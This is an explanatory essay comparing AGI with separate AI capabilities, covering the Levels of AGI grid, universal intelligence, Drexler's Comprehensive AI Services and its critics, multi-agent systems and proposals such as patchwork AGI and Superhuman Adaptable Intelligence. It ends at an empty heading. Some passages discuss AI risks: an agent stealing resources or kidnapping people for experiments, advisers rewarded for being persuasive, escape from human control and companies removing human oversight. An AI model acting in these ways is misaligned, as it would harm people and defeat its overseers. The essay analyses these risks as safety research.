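# Separate capabilities or one artificial general intelligence as the target of AI development

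## What "general" and "separate capabilities" mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that performs at or above human level across most cognitive tasks. Definitions differ on which tasks count, which humans the system is compared with, and how far above them it must perform. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) notes that many of the largest AI organisations now treat AGI as a target for the next decade. The alternative is to aim at separate capabilities, each with its own goal and test.

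A company that wants software to prove theorems, repair computer code, predict the shapes of proteins and settle insurance claims can build one system and judge it on all four jobs, plus whatever else its customers ask it to do. Or it can run four projects, each with its own data and its own test for when the work is finished. Both approaches have produced famous systems. ChatGPT, which attempts nearly any request that can be typed, is an example of the first, and AlphaFold, which only predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence, is an example of the second.

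The goal of building AGI is older than the term. Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 article on military technology, for machines that could replace human intelligence almost anywhere in industry or war. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book on broad, human-level AI. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that the working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for ideas, and the AI researcher Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's article only some years later. The word "general" came from psychology. Pei Wang's web introduction, *Artificial General Intelligence*, traces the concept to "general intelligence", the single factor that psychologists infer from people's scores on many different tests.

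People who argue over "AGI or separate capabilities" are often arguing about three different things. The first is whether a laboratory or funder should set one overall goal or a list of goals. The position paper *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues against making AGI the overall goal. The second is whether to train a system on a single task, a list of tasks or a huge mixture. The third is what to expect of the finished system, in particular whether good results on tested tasks are a reason to trust it on untested ones.

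An answer to one of these does not settle the others. For example, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google points out in an interview for Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Scientific American, September 2026) that developers train a language model on one specific task, predicting the next word, much as they train a chess engine on chess. But predicting the next word well takes grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world, so training on this one task produces a system that people can ask almost anything. The system's performance can still be uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes leading systems that match experts on graduate-level science questions but fail at some basic tasks or struggle with an unfamiliar interface.

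### Breadth and transfer

A capability is something a system can reliably do across a class of tasks, such as proving theorems. A system that has proved one particular theorem does not necessarily have that capability. A task distribution is a set of tasks with a weight on each, such as the task's share of wages or its share of the training examples. If the weights add up to one, and a system scores s₁ on a task with weight w₁, s₂ on a task with weight w₂, and so on, its overall score is the weighted average w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …. A high average can hide total failure on some tasks. For example, a system that scores 95% on tasks carrying nine tenths of the weight and zero on the rest still averages 85.5%.

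Breadth is the number of different tasks a system can do, however it learned to do them. Transfer is improvement on tasks the system was not trained on, caused by training on other tasks. A list of test results can establish breadth but not transfer, because a system that passes a thousand tests may have practised for every one of them. Establishing transfer requires an experiment, such as training one copy of a model with chess puzzles and another without them, then comparing the two on algebra.

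*Is Generality Just a Bag of Capabilities?*, an essay that grew out of a course on AGI strategy, illustrates the difference with two imaginary systems. System A has 1,000 specific capabilities and no transfer between them. System B has only 100, but they extend to new domains slightly outside its training. According to the essay, which system is more valuable depends on whether System B can keep extending its abilities, using what it can do in one domain to handle a neighbouring one, and using that to handle a domain further out.

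Some invented numbers show how much this matters. If each of System B's 100 capabilities extends to five new tasks and stops there, System B can do 600 things, which is still fewer than System A. If each new task opens up five more, System B can do 3,100 after the second round (100 + 500 + 2,500, ignoring overlaps), which is more than System A. But longer chains are less reliable. If each step works nine times in ten, a chain of seven steps works less than half the time. Saying that a system "generalises" is therefore not very informative without saying how far and how reliably. According to the essay, transfer that chains indefinitely might also lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, while breadth alone does not imply this.

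### The subtraction test

The essay also contains a harder challenge, which it calls the subtraction test. The question is whether anything of value would be missing if separate narrow models supplied everything people want from AGI: mathematical reasoning, long projects, automated research, and paid work of all kinds.

The author suspects not. When asked why they want generality, people tend to say they want adaptability, transfer, or the power to solve many problems, and the author counts each of these as a specific capability or a set of them.

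This argument is too quick, because adaptability is unlike the other items on the list. A developer can write a test in advance for theorem proving or claims handling, but adaptability is the ability to cope with tasks that nobody wrote down. If the list includes it, the subtraction test becomes trivial, since one of the "narrow" models is then a general learner under another name. If the list omits it, the separate models cannot do new tasks that come up later. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, calls the ability to learn new skills essential to generality because no developer can optimise a system in advance for every possible use.

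Another, smaller loss is that someone with four excellent separate programs still has to decide which one suits a problem and carry results from one to the next. Developers can automate that work, but it is one more thing to build, and it does not appear on a list of the individual jobs.

Other arguments for a single system concern cost. Models that share what they have learned across domains avoid learning the same things twice, and training in one domain may unexpectedly help in another. But the essay notes that large general models are expensive to train and run, and that training on everything can make a network lose old skills as it learns new ones, or get worse at one task because of training on another. The essay leans towards specialised models on cost, but it gives no figures and questions whether anyone could build an accurate cost model.

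There are several objections to the hope that AGI, once built, will solve all the remaining problems. No single method is best on every possible problem (the "no-free-lunch" theorem), building AGI may require solving many narrow problems first, and a brilliant problem-solver with the wrong goals could leave people worse off than a set of well-behaved narrow tools. The last objection is the strongest because it holds even if the general system is as capable as its builders hope.

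Developers may not be free to choose whether their systems are general, because generality may simply appear as models grow, whether or not they aim for it. The author accepts this as possible but asks which aspect of generality would grow. Breadth might grow faster than transfer, and the result would then look much more like System A than System B.

### How good and how general

How well a system performs is independent of how general it is. Musser's examples are a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig judged by generality alone when they announced in 2023 that AGI had already arrived. Other people now use "AGI" to mean something far above human level, which treats the two dimensions as one. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by both performance and generality, as systems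 that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

Morris and colleagues use a grid to separate performance from generality. They define performance as how a system compares with people on a given task, and generality as the range of tasks on which it reaches a chosen level of performance. They answer Agüera y Arcas and Norvig that generality has to come with performance, so a model that can write code or do mathematics, but makes mistakes too often, does not yet qualify.

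| Level of performance | Narrow: a clearly scoped task or set of tasks | General: a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | Calculator software, compilers | Human workers reached through a computer, as on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1. Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
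| 2. Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, toxicity detectors; language models on short essays and simple code | Not yet achieved |
| 3. Expert: at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generators Imagen and DALL-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
| 4. Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | Not yet achieved |
| 5. Superhuman: better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | Artificial superintelligence, not yet achieved |

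From Level 2 up, the comparison is with adults who have the relevant skill, so only people who are literate and fluent in English count when the task is writing English. Each rating sets a minimum, so a "Competent AGI" must at least reach the median of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, but may be far better than that on some of them. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated that year's chatbots Level 1 because the chatbots were competent at short essays and simple code but not at mathematics or at getting facts right. A revision in September 2025 renamed Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional". Genewein and colleagues wrote in 2026 that current models were superhuman in many respects but still not general enough.

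The calculator is in the top row of the grid, Level 0, which is for things that are not AI, however well they perform. The chess engine Stockfish is the grid's better example of a superhuman narrow system.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the grid's two columns make generality an either-or property, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises their view. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they instead grade generality separately on five levels, based on the number and variety of tasks a system has mastered.

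A deeper problem is that the right-hand column mixes breadth with transfer. The paper defines generality as a range of tasks, which is breadth, but the column heading requires that range to include learning new skills, which is closer to transfer. System A, with its 1,000 capabilities and no ability to extend them, looks general under the definition but is narrow under the heading, and would still be narrow with 10,000. Morris and colleagues leave open whether some tasks, such as learning new skills, should be compulsory. They also don't specify which tasks make up the test or what share of them a system must pass, though they guess that the share will be very high and probably below 100%. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), starts to fill this gap with a taxonomy of human cognitive abilities.

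### A score over every computable task

One way to avoid choosing the tasks is to include all of them. Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, did this with Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, begin from an informal definition, on which intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

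- π is the agent: any rule that takes the history of observations, actions and rewards so far and picks the next action.
- μ is an environment, which takes the same history and returns the next observation and reward, possibly with some randomness. A game of chess is an environment, and so is a guessing game with coins.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
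- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ(π), the sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight, and each extra bit of description halves it. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits about one in a million. The formula is therefore an average over a task distribution that contains every computable task and, in line with Occam's razor, favours the simple ones.

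Legg and Hutter use the chess computer Deep Blue to illustrate how their formula works. Deep Blue plays chess superbly, but chess has a small weight because it is fairly complex, and Deep Blue is useless in every other environment. A very basic learner might keep a table of which action brought reward after which observation, take the best-looking action nine times in ten and otherwise act at random. It would lose to Deep Blue at chess every time, but its universal intelligence is higher because it learns simple regularities in a vast number of environments. The grid of Morris and colleagues reports level and generality separately, while this measure combines them into one number that depends mostly on generality.

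The number also describes a learner rather than a set of skills, because the agent has to work out which environment it is in as it acts. Genewein and colleagues therefore say that the theoretical optimum should be compared with a model's architecture and training algorithm together. A trained language model is a fair comparison only if the ideal agent gets the same training data.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find the length of the shortest program for every input. K is therefore uncomputable, and researchers can only approximate it. The same is true of AIXI, the ideal agent that would achieve the maximum score. K also depends on the programming language used to measure length. Changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits, which theorists usually consider harmless, but ten extra bits cut an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand,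 enough to reorder the simple environments that matter most. Genewein and colleagues say explicitly that they don't use the measure literally. They take from it the idea that intelligence lies on a continuum, with human-level AGI somewhere on it.

They also raise the objection that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong target for a system that has to be useful in this one. Most of those worlds interest nobody. A developer could restrict the set to tasks of "current and future human interest", but would lose many of the theory's guarantees and have to decide which tasks qualify and how much each counts.

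## Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services: many services instead of one agent

Legg and Hutter's measure scores a single agent that has to learn every task for itself. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, described a different form of general intelligence in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a book-length report he wrote at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He describes a future in which AI can do any task people want done, although no single system can do them all. He calls this Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. A service is a task performed for a client, which can be a person or another program.

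In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo points out that Drexler's view of AI resembles his earlier view of nanotechnology. Drexler had promoted nanotechnology as a form of precise manufacturing rather than as machines that copy themselves. He likewise describes AI as a system of services, where other people imagined a single agent.

### From automated research to general ability

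Drexler starts with how people make AI systems. Some invent training algorithms, some build benchmarks, some design chips, and others test products or talk to customers. These tasks are only loosely connected, and none requires competence at everything, so developers can automate them one at a time. As they automate more tasks, AI tools help produce better AI tools, and progress speeds up.

In Drexler's account, AI development can improve recursively without any system rewriting itself. Discussions of an "intelligence explosion" have usually imagined one machine that redesigns itself until it is far beyond human control, but Drexler thinks ordinary research would produce advanced AI first. Any system able to improve itself would need to be excellent at AI development, and its makers could use that skill in their existing research long before the system was good at everything else.

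Drexler defines general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. Suppose a client asks for something that no existing system can do, and an automated research process delivers a system that can do it. The process has general intelligence by this definition, but the system it delivers doesn't need to be able to develop new capabilities itself.

In the subtraction test, a list of narrow models could not handle tasks that nobody had written down. Drexler solves this problem by adding a service that builds whatever services are missing, so customers still get adaptability, but from that added service.

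The products don't need far-reaching goals of their own either. In Drexler's example, a superhuman translator might draw on deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but its job is only to turn one text into another. Time spent plotting to acquire money or computers would not improve the translation, so developers who optimise the system for quality and efficiency will tend to remove any such activity. Some services will be agents, meaning systems that plan and act in the world, but the Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Comprehensive AI services* describes agency in this approach as an optional capability. Safety depends on each task having limits on its time, resources and scope.

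Drexler points out that software can separate learning from working, whereas people learn while they work. A skilled AI therefore doesn't have to keep changing. Self-driving cars can send their experience to a central service, which trains and tests a new version while the version on the road stays fixed. Tests are more informative when the delivered system is the same one that was tested.

Drexler concludes that a self-improving general agent would offer "no compelling value" beyond what services can provide. Advanced services would make such agents easier to build, however, and he expects someone to build one unless others actively prevent it. He also sees no sharp line between a safe set of services and a dangerous agent. He hopes the world will already have powerful advisory and security services by the time such an agent appears.

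### How services would design a building

Drexler sketches a general structure for engineering design, which would work roughly like this for a city that wants a new hospital. One service talks with the city's planners, looks at their sketches and produces an informal description of what they want. Another turns the description into technical requirements, such as floor area, load limits and a maximum cost, and checks with the planners when something is unclear. A group of services then proposes designs, simulates them, scores them against the requirements and tries again. Good partial designs go into a library for later projects.

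Other services compare the finished designs with competing ones and look for faults. After construction, experience with the building feeds back into the design system. Separate research services improve the design tools themselves. Drexler expects the real division of labour to be finer, since designing an aircraft frame has little in common with designing a computer chip.

The system also has to find the right service for each request. Drexler suggests representing tasks and services as vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and training the system so that a task and a suitable service get vectors pointing in similar directions. For a task vector t and a service vector s, the usual measure of similarity is

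cos(t, s) = (t · s) / (|t| × |s|)

The top line multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bottom line removes the effect of their lengths. The score is 1 for identical directions and, when the vectors have many entries, close to 0 for two directions chosen at random. Drexler pictures services as tiles covering a space of tasks, with bigger tiles for broader services. If a request falls into a gap between tiles, it goes to a slower service that trains a new model, and if that doesn't work, to a still slower one that does research. Searching is comparatively easy, since by 2017 an algorithm could find 100 close matches among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds.

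In the hospital project, people decide what the building is for, answer questions about the requirements and choose between designs that trade cost against comfort or risk. Drexler wants the design service to offer a set of options with honest estimates. If developers reward an adviser for results, its expected reward is the probability that the client accepts the advice multiplied by the value of the outcome, so the adviser can score higher by becoming more persuasive. To keep the advice honest, Drexler proposes scoring only the value of the outcome *given* that the client accepts, so that being more persuasive doesn't raise the score. He admits that competition may still favour systems that give appealing but bad advice.

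An AI safety paper by Nate Soares imagines that a superintelligent agent given the task of curing cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler replies that nobody needs to give the whole job to one agent. Different systems can model cells, develop techniques, run experiments, review proposals and allocate money. Laws and institutions already require human approval for experiments on living subjects and for clinical use, and AI tools could explain to the people responsible what a proposal would mean for patients.

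### Many tools or one compact method

Whether this division of labour can work depends partly on what intelligence is made of, which was already in dispute. In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on AI risk, debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether a single AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson thought a capable mind was a huge stock of tools and knowledge, accumulated piece by piece. If he is right, no team can get far ahead alone, because it would have to reinvent what everyone else has built.

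Yudkowsky thought that a few deep improvements to a general method could matter much more. He cited human evolution, in which a fairly small set of changes separated human brains from chimpanzee brains, yet humans have flown to the Moon, though evolution never selected them for it. Hanson credited much of this to culture, which lets people collect tools from one another over generations.

Yudkowsky and Hanson returned to the question in 2017, after DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules alone. After three days of playing itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky counted this as evidence for simple, powerful methods. Hanson answered that a simple method's success on one narrow class of problems is little evidence about how many methods a broadly capable system needs. He discussed Drexler's view in a February 2019 post,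 "How lumpy AI services?", where "lumpy" progress means a few large advances.

Large language models provide some evidence for both views. One training method now produces systems that translate, program and write essays, which fits Yudkowsky's view better. But the method needs a large part of humanity's written record, which looks like Hanson's accumulated stock.

The essay *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* frames the dispute as two hypotheses. It uses "compact" to mean not composed of many narrow parts. AIXI, Legg and Hutter's ideal agent, is therefore not compact, even though its formula is short.

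| | Compact hypothesis | Ensemble hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| What solves the problems | One efficient method that works across most real-world domains | Many narrow methods, with a procedure that selects, creates and combines them |
| Effect of better prediction in one domain | Better prediction in many others, including new ones | Little effect elsewhere, so the system must learn each domain |
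| How researchers make progress | They find a better version of the general method | They improve the narrow methods or the way the system combines them |
| Return on further investment | Gains can build on one another across domains | Gains shrink within each domain and stay there |
| Rise to strongly superhuman ability | Faster | Much slower, and perhaps not worth the cost |

The last two rows depend on how quickly returns shrink. If each extra million dollars spent on one domain brings half the gain of the previous million, no amount of money will bring more than twice the gain of the first million (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2). Under the ensemble hypothesis, an investor has to start again in the next domain. But the essay derives the rapid decline for a special case, where a predictor profits from something like betting or selling insurance. It warns that returns can rise instead in contests where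 the winner takes most of the prize.

*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* uses evidence from the human brain. People with damage to one region may lose the ability to recognise faces but still recognise objects. Babies can tell monkey faces apart at six months and are worse at it by nine months. Both findings suggest specialised machinery. But in people born blind, the visual cortex is used for other tasks, such as reading braille, which suggests that a more general learning method produces the specialised machinery.

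That mixture is close to what Drexler describes. The ensemble hypothesis allows a system to create narrow methods when it needs them, as his development services do. A compact method would not refute him, because developers could use it internally and still release narrow products. But it would weaken the economic case for those products. If skill in one domain carries over to the next, keeping the domains in separate systems loses some of that benefit.

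### Pressure towards agents

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer, argued in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that systems that only advise people will lose out to systems that act. His economic argument is that an advisory system has to wait for a person to read its advice, and in a business such as high-speed trading the opportunity has gone by then. He also argued that a system that chooses which data to collect, which calculations to run and which experiments to try will learn more than one that learns only from what it is given.

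Drexler accepts the economic point for fast, tactical decisions such as missile defence and financial trading. He rejects it for strategy, where quality matters more than speed. An AI that could make an excellent decision could also offer a person several excellent options, and even a leader in a hurry can choose among them. He adds that people in power usually want to keep it, which gives them a reason not to hand strategic decisions to an AI.

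Branwen's point about learning is harder to answer with a list of options. Drexler can reply that choosing experiments is a bounded task, and that he never excluded agents from his services. This reply seems right but incomplete. Branwen gives good reasons to expect that many services will act on their own, but an agent that runs a week of chemistry experiments doesn't need goals that extend beyond that week.

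Ngo worries about what happens when companies connect such agents. If a chief executive can no longer improve on the strategy that one AI proposes or on the way another carries it out, the company has little reason to keep the executive. If the company removes enough people for this reason, the separate services become one system, perhaps with an open-ended instruction to "maximise shareholder value". According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

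Keeping the executive as a formality would not help much, because someone who approves every recommendation on the grounds that the last thousand were good is no longer making the decisions. Drexler's argument therefore depends on people being able to judge the options, and he proposes AI critics and independent reviewers to help them. Whether companies would pay for this when a competitor skips it depends on regulation as much as technology.

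Combining services creates another problem, because a program that can assemble them to do any new task needs a broad understanding of the world and may have to follow a plan for months. Ngo points out that such an overseer looks a lot like the general agent that Drexler wanted to avoid, with all the other services as its tools. He expects Drexler to answer that the overseer could consist of bounded services. Drexler does argue that managing a chemical plant requires only a little of what the chemists and accountants know. But this answer depends on how well the work can be divided among services.

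### What gets lost between services

Ngo doubts that writing an essay divides well into separate services. While writing his comments, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had drawn from conversations, reading and background knowledge, and which changed as he wrote. He can't see how one service could understand the ideas and pass them to another that writes the essay. Anything the first service left out of its summary would be missing from the result.

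Ngo also appeals to the history of machine learning. Engineers used to divide a problem into stages and design what passed between them. Training one network on the whole problem, from raw input to final answer, has often worked better, because the network can find intermediate representations that no engineer would think of. He doesn't deny that a general system may have parts, but he objects to requiring that people specify or even understand them.

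Drexler answers that much of human knowledge comes in separate blocks. People learn organic chemistry and customer relations in parallel, and a company would gain little by merging the two jobs. He also cites a 2017 translation system by Noam Shazeer and colleagues that contained thousands of small "expert" networks. A managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them, and the experts specialised during training without anyone assigning their specialties.

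This example supports Ngo at least as much as Drexler. The experts came to specialise while being trained together as one system, and nobody chose their roles or the messages between them. Drexler's safety benefits come from parts with known jobs that engineers can test separately, so an expert that specialises in some odd feature of grammar doesn't provide those benefits.

People use the same mental abilities for most of what they do. If many services also need similar abilities, Ngo expects developers to save money by merging them. They would save more if the merged system could learn new tasks quickly instead of needing a new round of training, and such a system would be an AGI. He sees a trade-off because powerful services are hard to make safe individually, but weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

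Ngo still agrees with much of the forecast. He expects services to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before a single superhuman AGI exists. An AI might, for example, learn to imitate lawyers from court documents without understanding the law as they do. But he thinks unified agents would eventually overtake the services, and that safety researchers should concentrate on the agents. If agents posed a 50% risk and services a 5% risk, cutting the first by a tenth would remove five percentage points, while cutting the second by nine tenths would remove only four and a half. These numbers are illustrative, and the conclusion changes if work on services is much easier or if good services help to control the agents.

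### General models in specialised jobs

In 2019 Drexler wrote that for AI systems, "generality is a challenge, not a default". He found it hard to imagine what it would mean for one system to generalise across the full range of human knowledge, and he thought it would be surprising if a single network design were best for Go, face recognition and translation. OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 a month after the report came out. Since then developers have trained large base models on broad mixtures of text, images and code, then adapted them to particular jobs.

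In Drexler's task-space picture, a request that no existing service covers starts a project to develop a new one. With a language model, the user can often just describe the new task in a sentence. Much of the ability to provide new services is now inside the product, where Drexler thought nobody would need it. By 2023 he had accepted that language models significantly weakened his argument that a general system would be harder to build than a set of services, though he did not think they settled the matter.

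Other parts of his account have proved more accurate. A language model that checks insurance claims has broad knowledge but a narrow task, much like his translator. Developers also usually train a model centrally and release a fixed version, so learning and use remain largely separate.

Developers increasingly deploy these models in groups. In a design Anthropic described in June 2025, a lead agent running on Claude Opus 4 divided a research question into parts and sent them to agents running on the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which searched in parallel and reported back. On Anthropic's internal test, the group outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. It also used about fifteen times as many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) as an ordinary chat. Anthropic warned that the design suits questions with independent parts, and that most programming tasks have fewer such parts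 than research questions do.

Walden Yan of Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, described in the same month how such a group can fail. In his example, a lead agent divides up the job of copying the video game Flappy Bird. One agent misunderstands its part and makes a Super Mario-style background, another makes a bird that doesn't suit the game, and the lead agent has to combine them. This is a simpler form of Ngo's problem with the essay, because the agents needed to share more than their written instructions contained.

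Such groups divide labour as Drexler proposed, but they don't divide knowledge, because every member is a general model, often the same one with different instructions and tools. This makes it easy to assign a new role but weakens one of the safety benefits. Drexler wanted systems to check one another's work and thought they needed to be diverse to do so reliably, but two copies of a model are likely to miss the same mistake.

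### Patchwork AGI and societies of specialists

*Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025), by Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, considers what happens if general ability first appears in a group of agents, none of which is an AGI. The agents have different skills and tools, and they can communicate, delegate work and trade services. For instance, one might find documents, another might analyse them, and a third might have permission to make payments. Together they can do jobs that none of them could do alone. Tomašev and colleagues call such a group a "patchwork AGI".

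Drexler's services come out of a development process that people can inspect, whereas a patchwork of agents might form without anyone planning it, as companies connect their agents to each other's. Safety tests on each agent would not reveal what the whole group could do. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose confining agents to artificial markets that are sealed off from the real economy or only partly open to it. Rules would govern transactions, while records, reputations and human oversight would make it possible to trace harm and exclude bad participants. They present the patchwork as a hypothesis worth preparing for, and don't show that such a group already exists. The markets would protect only against the agents that use them.

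A proposal from Princeton comes closer to Drexler's original division of knowledge. In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) want to replace the pursuit of AGI with "societies" of small models, each superhuman in one domain. They object to giant general models mainly because of the energy needed to answer every query. They also think language models reason deeply only in fields such as mathematics and programming, where people have worked out precise concepts and rules.

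Their method starts with writing down such a structure for another field. In medicine, it might be a knowledge graph, a network of facts in which a link might record that a drug blocks an enzyme. A program follows chains of links to produce exercises whose answers it can check against the graph. Developers then train a small model on the exercises, so that it practises combining facts as well as recalling them. Belova and colleagues count a model as small if it has roughly 3 to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network.

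A modest general model serves as the orchestrator. If a user asks it to evaluate a new drug, it splits the question and sends the parts to a biochemistry model and a legal model, which reconcile their findings before the user gets an answer. Only the models relevant to the question need to run. When the law changes, developers can replace the legal model without changing the others. Belova and colleagues expect this design to use far less energy than a giant model and to let some societies of models run on a phone.

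The best precedents for these specialists come from areas where a program can check every step. AlphaGeometry, for example, combines a language model with a symbolic reasoning engine to solve olympiad geometry problems. Drug evaluation is harder to check. A knowledge graph can confirm that an exercise matches the recorded facts but not that the facts are complete, and a new drug may be dangerous because of an interaction that nobody has recorded. Direct comparisons with general models can test whether the specialists are better within their own domains.

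The orchestrator has the same difficulty as Ngo's overseer. To send a question about a drug's side effects to the right expert, it has to identify what expertise the question needs, and a small general model may lack the biochemistry needed to identify the question as partly legal. It also has to detect when no expert in the society covers the question. Belova and colleagues expect to approach the breadth of AGI by continually adding models to the library, so a person or another system has to identify what is missing and build it.

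## The proposal to replace AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that AI research should aim directly at the ability to acquire missing skills. They call this goal Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and until recently Meta's chief AI scientist, is one of the four authors.

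The proposal for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) consists of five claims. The first is that human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way, and the second is that an intelligence can be extremely useful without being general. The third is that researchers and companies do not agree on what AGI means, and that the existing definitions are inadequate. The fourth is that the field should therefore aim at SAI, and the fifth is that this aim points towards self-supervised learning and world models.

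The argument depends mostly on the first position. Humans evolved to survive, so they find walking easy and chess hard, while for computers walking is hard and chess is easy (Moravec's paradox). Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest chess player ever, but programs that are not especially difficult to write can beat him. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards.

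The chess example shows that human ability has limits. Whether those limits make people specialised depends on how many other things they can learn, and Goldfeder and colleagues themselves say that people can quickly learn a wide range of tasks.

### A map of AGI definitions

Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI by two questions. The first is whether a system must be able to do the tasks from the start or only be able to learn them. The second is which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. In their classification, "adaptive generalist" definitions concern learning in open environments, "cognitive mirror" definitions concern matching human abilities, and "economic engine" definitions concern useful work. SAI requires the ability to learn important tasks, including some that no human can do.

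They then say a good definition must be feasible, consistent and assessable. They reject Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence as infeasible, because no finite system can perform well in every computable environment. Hassabis defines AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task humans can, and they call this inconsistent because human abilities are not general. OpenAI's definition refers to "most economically valuable work", which they say nobody can assess without an ever-growing set of tests.

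Some of these verdicts are careless. The paper's table of definitions lists OpenAI's wording twice, once misattributed to Morris and colleagues, and finds a different fault with it each time. The paper also rejects the definition that Morris and colleagues actually proposed as impossible with finite resources. But that definition requires human-level performance on a wide range of tasks, which is a long but finite list.

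The charge of inconsistency depends on taking "general" to mean "without exception". General hospitals are called general even though they do not treat every illness. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field. They argue that the belief that humans are general has led researchers to aim at copying humans, a goal they consider too modest.

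### Speed of learning in place of a list of skills

The number of possible skills is unlimited, so no checklist can cover them all. Goldfeder and colleagues would instead give a system an unfamiliar task and measure how quickly it learns.

Suppose one system can do 900 office tasks but needs a month of retraining for each new one, while another can do only 300 but learns a new one every day. The first scores much higher on a checklist of tasks, but the second will overtake it in less than two years. If the office's work keeps changing, the second is probably the better purchase from the start.

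The speed at which a system learns a new task can be hard to measure. If one system needs ten examples and a week of computing, and another needs ten thousand examples and an hour, which is faster depends on whether examples or computing time is scarcer. Testers also have to decide how well a system must perform to count as having learned the task, and how much it may know beforehand. François Chollet's earlier definition of intelligence, which Goldfeder and colleagues call the closest to their own, accounts for a system's prior knowledge and experience.

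A tester must also choose the tasks. SAI covers tasks outside the human domain only if they have "utility", which Goldfeder and colleagues leave undefined. They mention economic value and societal agreement as possible standards and consider the choice largely separate from their argument. But the choice affects the measurement. A system that learns law quickly and plumbing slowly will score well or badly depending on how much each counts, so the tester again faces the problem of choosing a task distribution.

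### World models and the case against language models

Self-supervised learning means learning from unlabelled data, usually by hiding part of the data and predicting it. Goldfeder and colleagues think it can supply the broad knowledge that a fast learner needs, because it works on any data with internal structure. They acknowledge that it also produced the GPT models, but they disagree with the builders of those models about what a system should predict.

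A language model is autoregressive: it predicts the next token, adds it to the text and repeats. Goldfeder and colleagues prefer systems that predict a compact description of a situation. To plan a drive on a windy day, a system needs to predict where the other cars will be, but it can ignore how each leaf moves. A system that can predict how such a description changes after each possible action has a world model. It can try out plans internally before acting, and so may handle a new task with little or no practice. LeCun's own design of this kind is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. But SAI doesn't require any particular architecture, and Goldfeder and colleagues expect fast adaptation to need several kinds of model working together.

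Their main technical complaint about autoregressive models is that errors accumulate. LeCun put this as a formula in a 2024 lecture. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If e is 1%, a 100-token answer is correct 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer is correct about once in 23,000 attempts.

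The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake and makes mistakes at a constant rate. The first assumption fails for a coding agent that runs its program, reads the error message and fixes the fault. Under the formula, a model has an even chance of finishing 10,000 tokens correctly only if at most about one token in 14,000 is a fatal error. Language models do write long programs that work, so either fatal errors are that rare or the models repair many of them. Errors also accumulate in world models when a planner feeds each prediction into the next.

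LeCun goes further in his talks than the position paper does. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* collects remarks in which he advises researchers not to work on large language models and says that scaling them up will not produce human-level AI. The paper objects to concentrating research on one architecture, which would be a problem even if that architecture turned out to be good.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

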